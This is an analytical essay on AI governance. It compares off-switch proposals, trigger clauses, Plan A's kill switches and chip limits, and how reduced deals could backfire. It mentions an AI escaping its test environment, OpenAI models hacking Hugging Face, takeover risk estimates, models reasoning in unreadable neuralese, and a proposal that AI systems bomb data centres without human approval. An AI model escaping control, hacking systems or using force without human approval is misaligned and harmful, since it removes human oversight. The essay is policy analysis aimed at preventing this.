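MIRI made a similar proposal a year earlier, for very different reasons. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the world will need to halt frontier AI, possibly for decades. They accept that most governments disagree, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option to do so. They call this option an off switch, meaning the equipment, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide.

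The switch could have several levels. A government might first deal with an emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer, then pause development for months or years, and only then begin a long moratorium. The smallest version would work only inside the United States. Much of the design is still missing. For example, Barnett and Scher ask whether a president would have the legal power to halt AI development tomorrow.

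| Preparation | Radical optionality | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Security for weights and algorithms | Yes, through voluntary standards | Yes, to keep dangerous models from spreading |
| Finding chips and checking their use | Not on the list | Central |
| Power to shut AI projects down | No new emergency powers | Central |
| Reach | National, with information shared among allies | Worldwide, including China |

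Both pairs of authors seek support from people who disagree with them. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI is a bad idea, but say that people who want one should still support their measures. Barnett and Scher say that people can support an off switch without sharing their view of the risks. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies might also benefit, because if the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies would probably prefer a government that knew how to target it.

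The main disagreement is over the power to shut projects down. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They cite the Department of War, which they believe abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They concede that people might want the government to take the same steps in a real emergency. Barnett and Scher accept that an off switch could also serve authoritarian ends, but think that control by several countries would reduce the danger. A switch that worked only inside the United States would lack that protection, though a government could build that version soonest.

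### Lists of low-regret policies

Several groups have looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if their forecasts were wrong. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists options drawn from that meeting, including war games, government testing of models, secure channels for companies to report problems, and a coordinating office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

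*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, also proposes a standby plan. Officials would work out now how to require companies to share information and test for dangerous capabilities, and keep the plan ready in case voluntary cooperation failed. This would take very few resources and could save months.

The most detailed list comes from Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises their IFP report. Besides not penalising cautious companies and countries, each policy has to pass four tests:

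- It targets only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It does little to slow the spread of existing AI.
- It is cheap, or useful even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
- It does not create a regulator that officials or companies could easily misuse.

Fist and colleagues recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. They also recommend tighter export controls, which they think could raise the American advantage in compute over China from about 10 times to well over 100 times. Marsh is unsure whether chip controls help, and has similar doubts about securing data centres against foreign spies, because that security could also hide an intelligence explosion from everyone else. Whether a policy is low-regret therefore depends partly on whether a larger American lead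 would make the world safer. Testing, hiring and whistleblower protection avoid most of this dispute.

Marsh's proposed joint committee of Congress, which would investigate AI for two years, also belongs with these measures. Marsh wants a new committee because the natural candidates, Commerce in the Senate and Science in the House, are overburdened and have no subcommittees focused on AI. Few of their members know the subject well, and AI affects the work of almost every other committee. A joint committee could bring together the best-informed members of both houses and let them discuss confidential material. It would also build knowledge of AI outside the executive branch. But it would only investigate, and its expertise could be lost after two years unless Congress kept the staff.

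### How a trigger clause works

A trigger clause brings a stronger rule into force when a stated event or capability occurs. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules to avoid regulating too early. Trigger clauses can also win support from people who disagree about the future. A senator who doubts that AI will ever automate AI research can vote for a limit that applies only if it does, because the senator expects the limit never to apply.

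Lawmakers could choose among several kinds of trigger. The simplest is an input, such as the cost of training a model, but thresholds based on inputs go out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such thresholds, though they admit that voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature.

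A capability trigger is closer to what worries lawmakers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for AI that can automate much of research and development or work alone for long periods. The trigger could also be an incident, such as an AI escaping its test environment, or the failure of a softer rule, as in Egan and colleagues' standby plan.

In July 2026, after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Unless the law defined that phrase tightly, a cautious secretary might never find a system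 dangerous enough to shut down, because each order would invite a lawsuit and blame for a false alarm. A loose definition could also let a vindictive secretary use the power against a company that had annoyed the president.

Numerical thresholds help, but applying them still requires judgement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic has proposed a bill that applies when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and that would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. It would cause 100 deaths on average, but most likely none. The law has to specify whether such a model meets the threshold. If it counts only deaths that have already happened, it will apply too late to prevent them.

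Lawmakers also have to decide who judges whether the trigger has occurred. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would require companies to report internal models able to "materially accelerate" AI research. Each company would make the first judgement about what "materially" means, and would have a reason to set a high threshold. Even a precise figure leaves room for argument, as METR and Anthropic showed when they described the speed-up in Anthropic's research differently. An agency may be more neutral than the company, but a reader commenting on Bullock's article warns that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same holds for an AI regulator, the president could dismiss the official responsible for the judgement over a decision the president dislikes.

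### One clause from trigger to enforcement

Suppose Congress wanted the 80/20 rule to apply only after AI had greatly accelerated AI research. A clause might work like this:

1. **Trigger.** AI makes a company's research at least three times faster than it would otherwise be. The law names the method of measurement.
2. **Reports.** Each frontier company sends CAISI its figure every three months. CAISI can also run its own tests, and employees can contact it directly.
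3. **Finding.** CAISI publishes its finding within 14 days. If a company withholds data, the law assumes that it has crossed the threshold.
4. **First limit.** Within another seven days, the company cuts research to 20% of its compute for 90 days. No official has to approve this.
5. **Second test.** An independent evaluator repeats the measurement during the 90 days. If the result is the same, the limit continues until the company shows that it can control its research AIs. The commerce secretary can lift the limit early, but has to publish the reasons.
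6. **Enforcement.** Auditors check compute records and network traffic. A company that breaks the limit pays a fine that grows daily, and after 30 days the government can order its data centres to cut off the research chips.

If a company crossed the threshold just after sending a report, the limit would begin up to 112 days later (91 + 14 + 7). At three times the normal speed, the company would make about 11 months of ordinary research progress in that time. If its AIs had just automated coding when it crossed the threshold, the delay would take up almost a third of the year that Lifland expects before AIs could take over in an open race. Monthly reports would shorten the delay to about 51 days, or five months of ordinary progress. A rule that requires an email every few months may be adequate for learning about AI but too slow for triggering a limit.

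The second test reduces false alarms. Suppose CAISI tests five companies four times a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that a company has crossed the threshold. CAISI would raise about one false alarm a year. If the law required two independent tests to find a crossing before any limit applied, false alarms would fall to about one every 20 years. But if each test detects 90% of real crossings, both would detect only 81%, and the limit would start later. The clause therefore imposes a short limit after one test and a longer one after two. The second evaluator should use a different method from the first, because two evaluators using the same flawed method would tend to make the same mistakes.

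### Whether a government would use its power

A government can have a power for years and never use it. Winter and Bullock give an example that counts against their view. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. The agency's job was to follow energy markets, so it probably didn't make this mistake because it lacked knowledge of the subject. A well-staffed AI agency might make the same mistake.

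Capacity can also disappear. AI companies did not object to the basic idea of the Biden administration's reporting rule, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, which was easier to undo than a statute would have been.

There is better evidence that governments use powers in ways their drafters did not intend. Winter and Bullock say their measures do not lend themselves to abuse. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic and supports all their recommendations, doubts this because a motivated government can often turn an authority into a much more forceful one than its drafters imagined. The Trump administration's use of export controls against a Claude model fits this pattern, but it is poor evidence that the US government would act against loss of control, where the warning signs may be harder to interpret.

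A trigger clause makes inaction less likely because the limit takes effect unless officials stop it. It also removes some of the flexibility that radical optionality is meant to preserve. Fist and colleagues' plan keeps more of that flexibility. CAISI would set risk thresholds in advance, but a breach would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources from automated research to safety work and wider use of AI. This would be easier to pass than a trigger clause, but officials could also ignore it more easily.

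### Preparations that cannot wait

Officials could draft a shutdown order in weeks, but they could not train a team of inspectors or invent a reliable way to check chips in that time. Fist and colleagues report that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used. These researchers need hardware to test on, and a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. Fist and colleagues propose shared test sites and a contest in which teams make mock agreements, with prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. Work on the chip registry and the inference-only retrofit should also start early, because they could not be built in weeks either.

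The spread of AI models sets another deadline. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models trail the American frontier by about eight months. If an American company reached a dangerous capability first, and the example clause took 112 days to apply, the government would have a little over four months left before others caught up. An off switch cannot recall published weights, so a government that wants to keep the off switch as an option needs the power to delay the release of weights before anyone develops a model that is too dangerous to publish. Neither Winter and Bullock's list nor the 80/20 rule includes that power.

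## The case against even a reduced plan

A power to delay the release of weights is useful only if someone is likely to build a dangerous model and officials can be trusted with that power. Some critics deny the first condition and others deny the second, so both groups would reject most reduced versions as well as the full Plan A.

### Doubts about superintelligence

In a July 2026 statement that Mowshowitz reprints, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that *AI 2040* seemed so implausible that he was not sure where to start. He described a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't.

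Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the view that Lee rejects into three claims: that an intelligence explosion is near, that it will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Strict plans depend mainly on the first two claims, because an AI could escape human control without first transforming the economy.

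In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) denies the second claim. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepted that a company might achieve self-improvement in the lab. He denied that superintelligence or economic upheaval would automatically follow, because the bottlenecks are outside the lab. New medicines need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, and factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric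 power. His team also found that the accuracy of AI agents had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

One claim in the lecture soon looked out of date. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, and illustrated the point with a quip from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. But the proof fits another of Narayanan's claims, that AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

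His point about bottlenecks is stronger, but it applies more to AI's benefits than to its dangers. A hospital may have to change its rules before it can use a new model, whereas an AI company can use it for AI research the same day. AI's unreliability is also less reassuring when an attack has to succeed only once.

Some evidence now supports the first of the three claims. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that the company was about to go public and had an interest in showing an acceleration.

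The futurist Ramez Naam, who also set out his doubts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), argues that steep diminishing returns make a runaway process improbable. The outcome depends on how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months and each advance doubles the speed of research. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third about 7, and even an endless series of advances would take only four years in total. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. METR's finding suggests that AI can speed up research, but it doesn't show how much harder the next advance will be.

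METR's estimate still changed many forecasts. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the *AI 2027* forecast is now that AI will beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks the competitive culture of the leading labs amplifies every fear about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. Those missed predictions are a good reason to distrust any particular date, but a weak reason to expect decades of safety.

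Like Lee, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that an AI would be omnipotent. He argues that even a misaligned AI without safeguards would fail to take over the world, because intelligence does not make it all-knowing or all-powerful. *what if superintelligence is just weak* replies that an AI would only have to be better than humans to take over. The case for restraining AI does not depend on its being omnipotent, though how much better than humans it would have to be is an open question.

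### What follows for people who disbelieve

Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and anything like it. However, Mowshowitz's *The Three AI Pills* (2026) argues that less burdensome measures (audits, liability, transparency and more government expertise) are worthwhile even for people who expect very capable AI but no superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency, but they warn in a 2025 essay that compromise on other measures is unlikely to work. Restricting who can have powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market. Open models would make society more resilient against ordinary misuse, but could unleash a superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they return to the difficulty of finding a middle ground. A reduced plan that restricts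 access to models would leave society less resilient against ordinary misuse, which they consider the more likely problem.

But Narayanan's account also implies that a training pause of a year or two would reduce growth only slightly. He says that today's models could already transform the economy, and that the remaining barriers will gradually fall even if the models stop improving. Suppose someone gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving by 2040. If Lifland's estimates apply whenever it does arrive, choosing Plan A over an open race would still cut the overall risk of takeover by about two percentage points (5% of 47 points). For that person, the decision may depend less on lost growth than on how governments would use their new powers.

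Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he has no idea whether AI will stay a normal technology. He would spend money on defences that are useful either way, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. He also suggests that people on both sides of that question agree in advance on triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a pause. Unemployment is a poor trigger because a few companies could automate AI research long before a quarter of workers lost their jobs.

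### Who could read people's AI use

Naam also belongs to the second group of critics. He grants that Plan A has "anti-authoritarian intent" but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He does support third-party audits.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains how governments could use Plan A for surveillance. The plan puts almost all AI use in data centres where optical taps give governments physical access to readable traffic. The AI Futures Project expects people to rely on AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government that misused the taps could read most of what its citizens and opponents were working on.

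Other participants in the discussion replied that the US government can already spy on conversations with commercial models, at least in theory, and that few people run models on their own machines. But officials now have to get the records from a company and give a reason, and direct access would remove both requirements. Plan A would also ban further development of open models, which protect even people who don't use them. A mid-sized company can run one on its own servers, and someone who starts to fear the government can switch to one.

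Plan A is meant to protect privacy by allowing AI use that leaves no record, but according to the critique, nothing enforces this. A government would risk losing its chips if it broke the limits on AI development, but would face no comparable penalty for secretly storing conversations. The critique calls the privacy rules a "completely detachable" part of the plan and predicts that governments will drop them.

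The risk grows when governments scale a plan down, because negotiators tend to keep the parts that one side insists on. Washington and Beijing each want to know what the other's chips are doing, but neither needs privacy protections for the other's citizens. Governments could also drop the privacy rules without weakening the plan's other checks, so the rules are not essential by the first half of the earlier test. They probably are essential by the second half, because a government will find privacy hard to restore once it has years of records and agencies that depend on them.

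How much user data a reduced plan exposes depends on which checks it keeps. Neither the chip registry nor a cap on network speed requires anyone to read the traffic. Network taps are more intrusive because they copy everything. If inspectors reran one request in a thousand, someone who made 20 requests a day would have about seven rerun each year, but users would have to trust that the rules and equipment limit inspectors to that sample. A government could drop the taps and keep the registry and speed cap, but it would miss more cheating.

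### Punishment without a procedure

Because Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, a serious disagreement could leave the parties relying on threats to destroy each other's chips. The critique argues that these threats work badly when neither side can be sure the other has crossed the line. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows the other would see one. For AI, the signal would be more like a judgment by a divided panel of experts that some research had become dangerous.

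A government might also carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. An unstable president could trigger that destruction on impulse. Leaders might refuse to accept these definite new dangers to reduce a danger from AI that seems diffuse and uncertain.

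The critic doubts that the procedure was left out by accident, because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. A vote between two countries can end in a tie, and both may be unwilling to let third countries break it.

The two governments could avoid the need for a tie-breaker by agreeing in advance whether disputed research must stop or may continue. Requiring it to stop would let either side veto research, while allowing it to continue would let either side veto limits. The leading country would probably dislike having to stop, since two 90-day stops could use up a six-month lead if its rival caught up through permitted research in the meantime. One short stop, with joint tests before it ends, would be easier to accept.

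### Whether the alternatives are worse

Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how it was trained and regulated. He thinks Plan S is the only one that could reasonably be called less frightening in this respect. He accepts that the United States and China could start Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but says this is equally true of the other plans. He also thinks even a loose deal is better than none. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes Plan A as a floor, meaning that anyone proposing an alternative should have to show that it leads to something at least as good.

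A commenter argued that for every plan to spread power, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the governments running it keep the power for themselves, and that those governments would always prefer the second plan. This is too sweeping, because constitutions do restrain governments that would rather have more power. But restraint usually requires people outside the government who can notice an abuse and act on it.

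Kokotajlo's comparison therefore defends the full Plan A better than it defends a reduced version. He expects power to spread because research would be open and many companies and countries could catch up, but he also considers openness the part least likely to pass. A version that kept the taps but made research secret would give governments the same access to private conversations with much less public scrutiny. It could be worse for privacy than an open race in which people could still run open models themselves.

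### Safeguards and their effect on support

Several safeguards would at least partly answer the second group. No poll has tested them, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Safeguard | Objection it addresses | Likely effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed checks that report only whether a data centre passed | Inspectors could read private requests | Higher among users and companies, but the equipment takes longer to develop |
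| Storing only requests that software flags as dangerous, telling the user, and deleting harmless ones | Governments could build up records on everyone | Higher among voters, lower among security agencies |
| Independent audits of the privacy rules | Governments could drop the rules unnoticed | Higher in Congress, lower in Beijing and perhaps the White House |
| Open models below a set level of capability | A few providers would control AI | Higher among developers, lower among people who fear engineered pandemics |
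| Deadlines and a default rule for disputes | Rivals can punish but not settle | Higher once agreed, but talks could fail over the details |

Within the United States, the privacy safeguards would probably gain more support than they lost. They could win over some critics like Naam, who already supports audits, and they would make the plan less harmful if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about superintelligence. Companies that object to inspections mainly because of the cost would still object.

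The same safeguards would probably make agreement with China harder. Beijing has little reason to let foreign auditors check whether it reads its own citizens' requests. One participant in the discussion of the critique expects European governments to build reliable joint checks anyway, because they would want to process state secrets without spying on one another. The critic doubts that foreigners would get to use such a system.

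Congress could avoid part of this conflict by putting the American privacy rules in the same law that authorises inspections. The inspectors' authority could expire every year unless an independent auditor certified that the government was following the rules. A later Congress could repeal that condition, but only by a public vote.

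## Can half a plan be worse than none?

A version of Plan A that kept the network taps but dropped openness could leave people with less privacy than an open race would. Partial reforms can backfire in this way according to a general result in economics, the theorem of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If the best outcome depends on several conditions and one cannot be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

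For example, suppose one company makes all the paint in a town, and its factory pollutes the river. Making each tin costs $20 and does $30 of damage to the river. The company can sell *Q* tins at a price of 100 − *Q* dollars. The town could let competitors in or charge a $30 tax on every tin. The table shows what the tins are worth to their buyers, minus the cost of making them and the damage to the river.

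| Reform | Price | Tins sold | Net benefit to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $60 | 40 | $1,200 |
| Competition only | $20 | 80 | $800 |
| Tax only | $75 | 25 | $938 |
| Both | $50 | 50 | $1,250 |

Suppose a monopolist pollutes a river, and the government can introduce competition, a pollution tax, or both. Introducing both is best, but either one alone is worse than neither. The monopolist's high price also happened to limit pollution, so competition without a tax doubles it.

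The theorem means that nobody can assume a reduced version is an improvement just because the full plan is. It does not imply that half measures usually do harm. For strict AI plans, the most worrying case is a deal that slows AI development while the stock of chips keeps growing.

### Chips that pile up under a deal

Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought describes this danger in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, governments hold back software progress from about 2030, but companies keep building data centres. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it.

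The formula used earlier for secret projects also works in reverse:

speed-up = (growth in compute)^0.78

If compute grows a hundredfold and the deal then collapses, AI progress would be about 36 times faster than at the start. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about ten days in 2033. This assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes progress about six times faster. Kokotajlo's milder guess in the Lawfare interview is three times, and Davidson uses five.

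| Estimate | Speed-up from 10 times more compute | Year-long explosion after a collapse in 2033 | After a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 3 times | 6 weeks (9 times faster) | 4.5 days (81 times) |
| Davidson | 5 times | 15 days (25 times) | 14 hours (625 times) |
| AI Futures Project | 6 times | 10 days (36 times) | 7 hours (1,300 times) |

The AI Futures Project's 80% interval for 2033 runs from six days to a month. All these figures assume that the new chips survive the collapse, that their owners devote them to research, and that the AIs start from the same level as in 2030. They also assume that an estimate about cutting compute tenfold still holds when compute grows much more than tenfold, which is hard to believe for 2040.

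Some research also takes time no matter how many chips are available. One comment on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the example of an attempt that takes a week to produce results. Ten such attempts, each building on the last, would take ten weeks, seven times as long as the formula allows for the whole explosion.

On the other hand, the formula leaves out a second stockpile, the published algorithms that governments have banned as too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. Many more countries and companies would also have enough chips to try, and any one of them could restart the race.

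How much of this the deal caused depends on what would have happened without it. The comparison assumes that the explosion would otherwise have come in 2030, when there were far fewer chips. If it would not have come before 2033 anyway, the deal caused less of this, because companies would have bought many of those chips without it.

### Whether the delay is still worth having

A faster explosion is not necessarily a more dangerous one, because safety researchers would have had three more years to prepare. Let *r* be the risk of takeover without a deal, *h* the risk if a deal holds, and *b* the risk if it breaks down. The deal reduces the overall risk as long as its chance of breaking down is less than:

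(r − h) ÷ (b − h)

Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 75% in an open race and 28% under Plan A. Even if a broken deal made takeover certain, the deal would be worth making unless its chance of breaking down was above 65%. (His 28% probably already allows for some broken deals, so the true limit may be higher.)

The limit is much lower for a more optimistic person. Suppose the risk is 10% without a deal, 4% if the deal holds, and 50% if it breaks down and sets off an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. The deal is then worth making only if its chance of breaking down is below 13%. Lifland puts the chance that an agreement fails within five years at 35–40%, well above that limit. At the same rate, the chance over ten years is about 60%, which is close to the limit even for a pessimist who assumes the worst about a broken deal.

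Davidson makes the same point by comparing a 99% risk of disaster with a 10% risk. People who think disaster is almost certain lose little if the explosion speeds up, but people who think AI will probably go well could lose a lot. Supporters of Plan A most need to win over the second group, so a reduced version that drops the protection against a collapse may be less safe and also lose votes.

### Destroying the new data centres

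The AI Futures Project proposes making the build-up reversible. If the deal ends, the new data centres must be removed, so that the race resumes with roughly the chips that existed before the deal. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo calls this the plan's fourth founding principle and says that without it, slowing down, publishing research and spreading AI widely would create a new danger.

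The kill switches described earlier are the main way to do this. According to Davidson, American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. In case someone sabotages the switches, Plan A has a backup that Kokotajlo calls "very dumb", in which the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each side could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would wreck their chips first. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without any of this, but would be riskier.

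Even the backup would need considerable political will. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks this problem could be solved if the economics worked out.

Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres would work in time. If an intelligence explosion takes ten days, inspectors who need several days to notice it may be too late. The cheating country could also copy its model weights and algorithms to another site before losing its data centres, or send troops to defend them. A third country with frontier AI would add another difficulty, because if some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could destroy them all without the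 other's help.

His greatest worry is that nobody would carry out the threat. As in nuclear deterrence, China might hold back from destroying American data centres for fear that the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return, and that fear would protect the country that was cheating.

Carrying out the threat would also do more economic damage each year. At Plan A's rate of growth, new chips would make up about 80% of the world's compute after one year and 99% after three. Chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed as well, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild, and by the late 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying an economy. The threat is therefore most believable in the first year or so, when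 a collapse would do the least damage.

He suggests that reliable AI systems could decide instead, and bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. A government with little public support seems very unlikely to propose this, since the deal is meant to stop people from losing control of AI.

If the threat failed, the balance of power would change too. Davidson reports that the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the deal. America's ten-to-one advantage would have shrunk to less than two to one, and Chinese companies would know all the published algorithms. An American official who expects the kill switches to fail therefore has a good reason to reject the rest of Plan A.

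### Limiting compute instead

Davidson leans towards doing the opposite of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, and companies would slowly improve AI through better software. The AI Futures Project lists a related idea, GPU arms control, among the plans it would like someone to work out in detail. Countries would limit how many AI chips they own or how many they add each year, much as past treaties limited weapons.

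A limit can allow some growth. If it let the world's compute double every year, compute would grow eightfold in three years. An explosion would then be about five times faster than at the start, compared with 36 times faster under Plan A.

The main drawback is that improving AI through better software may be more dangerous than improving it with more chips. Companies with plenty of compute can run huge models that reason in readable English, but with less compute they would have a stronger incentive to use smaller models that reason in neuralese. New software also reaches secret projects more easily than chips do, though Davidson thinks better security and algorithms that work only at large scale would help.

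Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he argues that if governments started by limiting chips, they could easily change their minds and allow more later if software turned out to be too risky. But if they started with Plan A and then found that the kill switches didn't work, they would have to persuade people to scrap valuable data centres and factories.

This argument is even stronger for a reduced plan, because kill switches controlled by a foreign rival are an obvious thing for negotiators to give up, and a limit on chips still works without them. A chip limit would, however, sacrifice much of the rapid growth that Plan A offers voters in return for their patience, and chipmakers would fight it.

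### Which reduced versions lose this protection

| Reduced version | What builds up while it lasts | What happens if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A without kill switches | About 100 times more compute in three years, and banned algorithms | A much faster race |
| Plan A with a limit on compute | Banned algorithms, but few extra chips | A somewhat faster race |
| Inspections and openness without limits | Nothing is held back | The race continues with less information |
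| The 80/20 rule | Chips that serve customers | Companies could have five times more compute for research |
| A 90-day limit under a trigger clause | Three months of new chips | A slightly faster race |
| Chip registry, audits, whistleblower protection | Nothing is held back | Governments lose information |

The riskiest version in the table is the one that looks closest to the full plan. As the theorem of the second best suggests, a negotiator who has lost the kill switches may do better to change other provisions too than to keep the rest of Plan A intact. The agreement could limit chips, or shorten the pause so that less builds up during it. An agreement with inspections but no limits avoids the problem but does not slow the race.

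Domestic rules carry a milder form of the risk. An American government could repeal the 80/20 rule in a single vote, and no foreign rival would have the right to switch off the chips. But even if a company's research compute then jumped fivefold, a company that used half its compute for research before the rule would have only twice as much research compute as if the rule had never existed.

### Whether weak measures drain support for strong ones

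A weak measure could also do harm while it is in force, by persuading people that the problem is under control. The best-known evidence comes from climate policy and concerns nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. The economist Richard Thaler had remarked that critics who said nudges displace stronger policies cited only a newspaper opinion piece. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this lack of evidence led them to run six experiments, which they published in 2019.

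Most participants were Americans recruited online. They imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also adopt a nudge that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. In later experiments, some participants decided whether to adopt the nudge before they saw the tax.

| Comparison | Participants | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support when the nudge was also on offer, or came first |
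|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, same description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, tax described as painful | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| New sample, painful tax, green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| New sample, painful tax, retirement-savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge before tax | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Nudge before tax, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |

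Across the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.37. That is about twice the effect of radical tactics on support for moderates in the experiments described earlier. However, chance could explain the drop in either of the two repeats taken alone. The retirement nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect ran in only one direction, since seeing the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

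Participants rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, with 757 people, support for the tax fell from 70% to 60% when the nudge came first. Support was 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and 73% when they explained that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the nudge. Hagmann and colleagues therefore found a simple way to prevent the loss of support, which is to tell people how little the smaller measure would achieve.

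Voluntary action by companies can have a similar effect. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' modest voluntary programmes. All three groups became less interested in strict government rules, most strongly when every company in an industry took part. An earlier draft reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. Malhotra explains in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies may use such programmes to signal that they are solving the problem themselves.

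Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside assessors work at their companies, which is a voluntary programme of this kind. If these results apply here too, pressure for a law requiring access would fall most once the other leading companies had joined, even if they could all still withdraw it. But voluntary steps have not made the companies reject all regulation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

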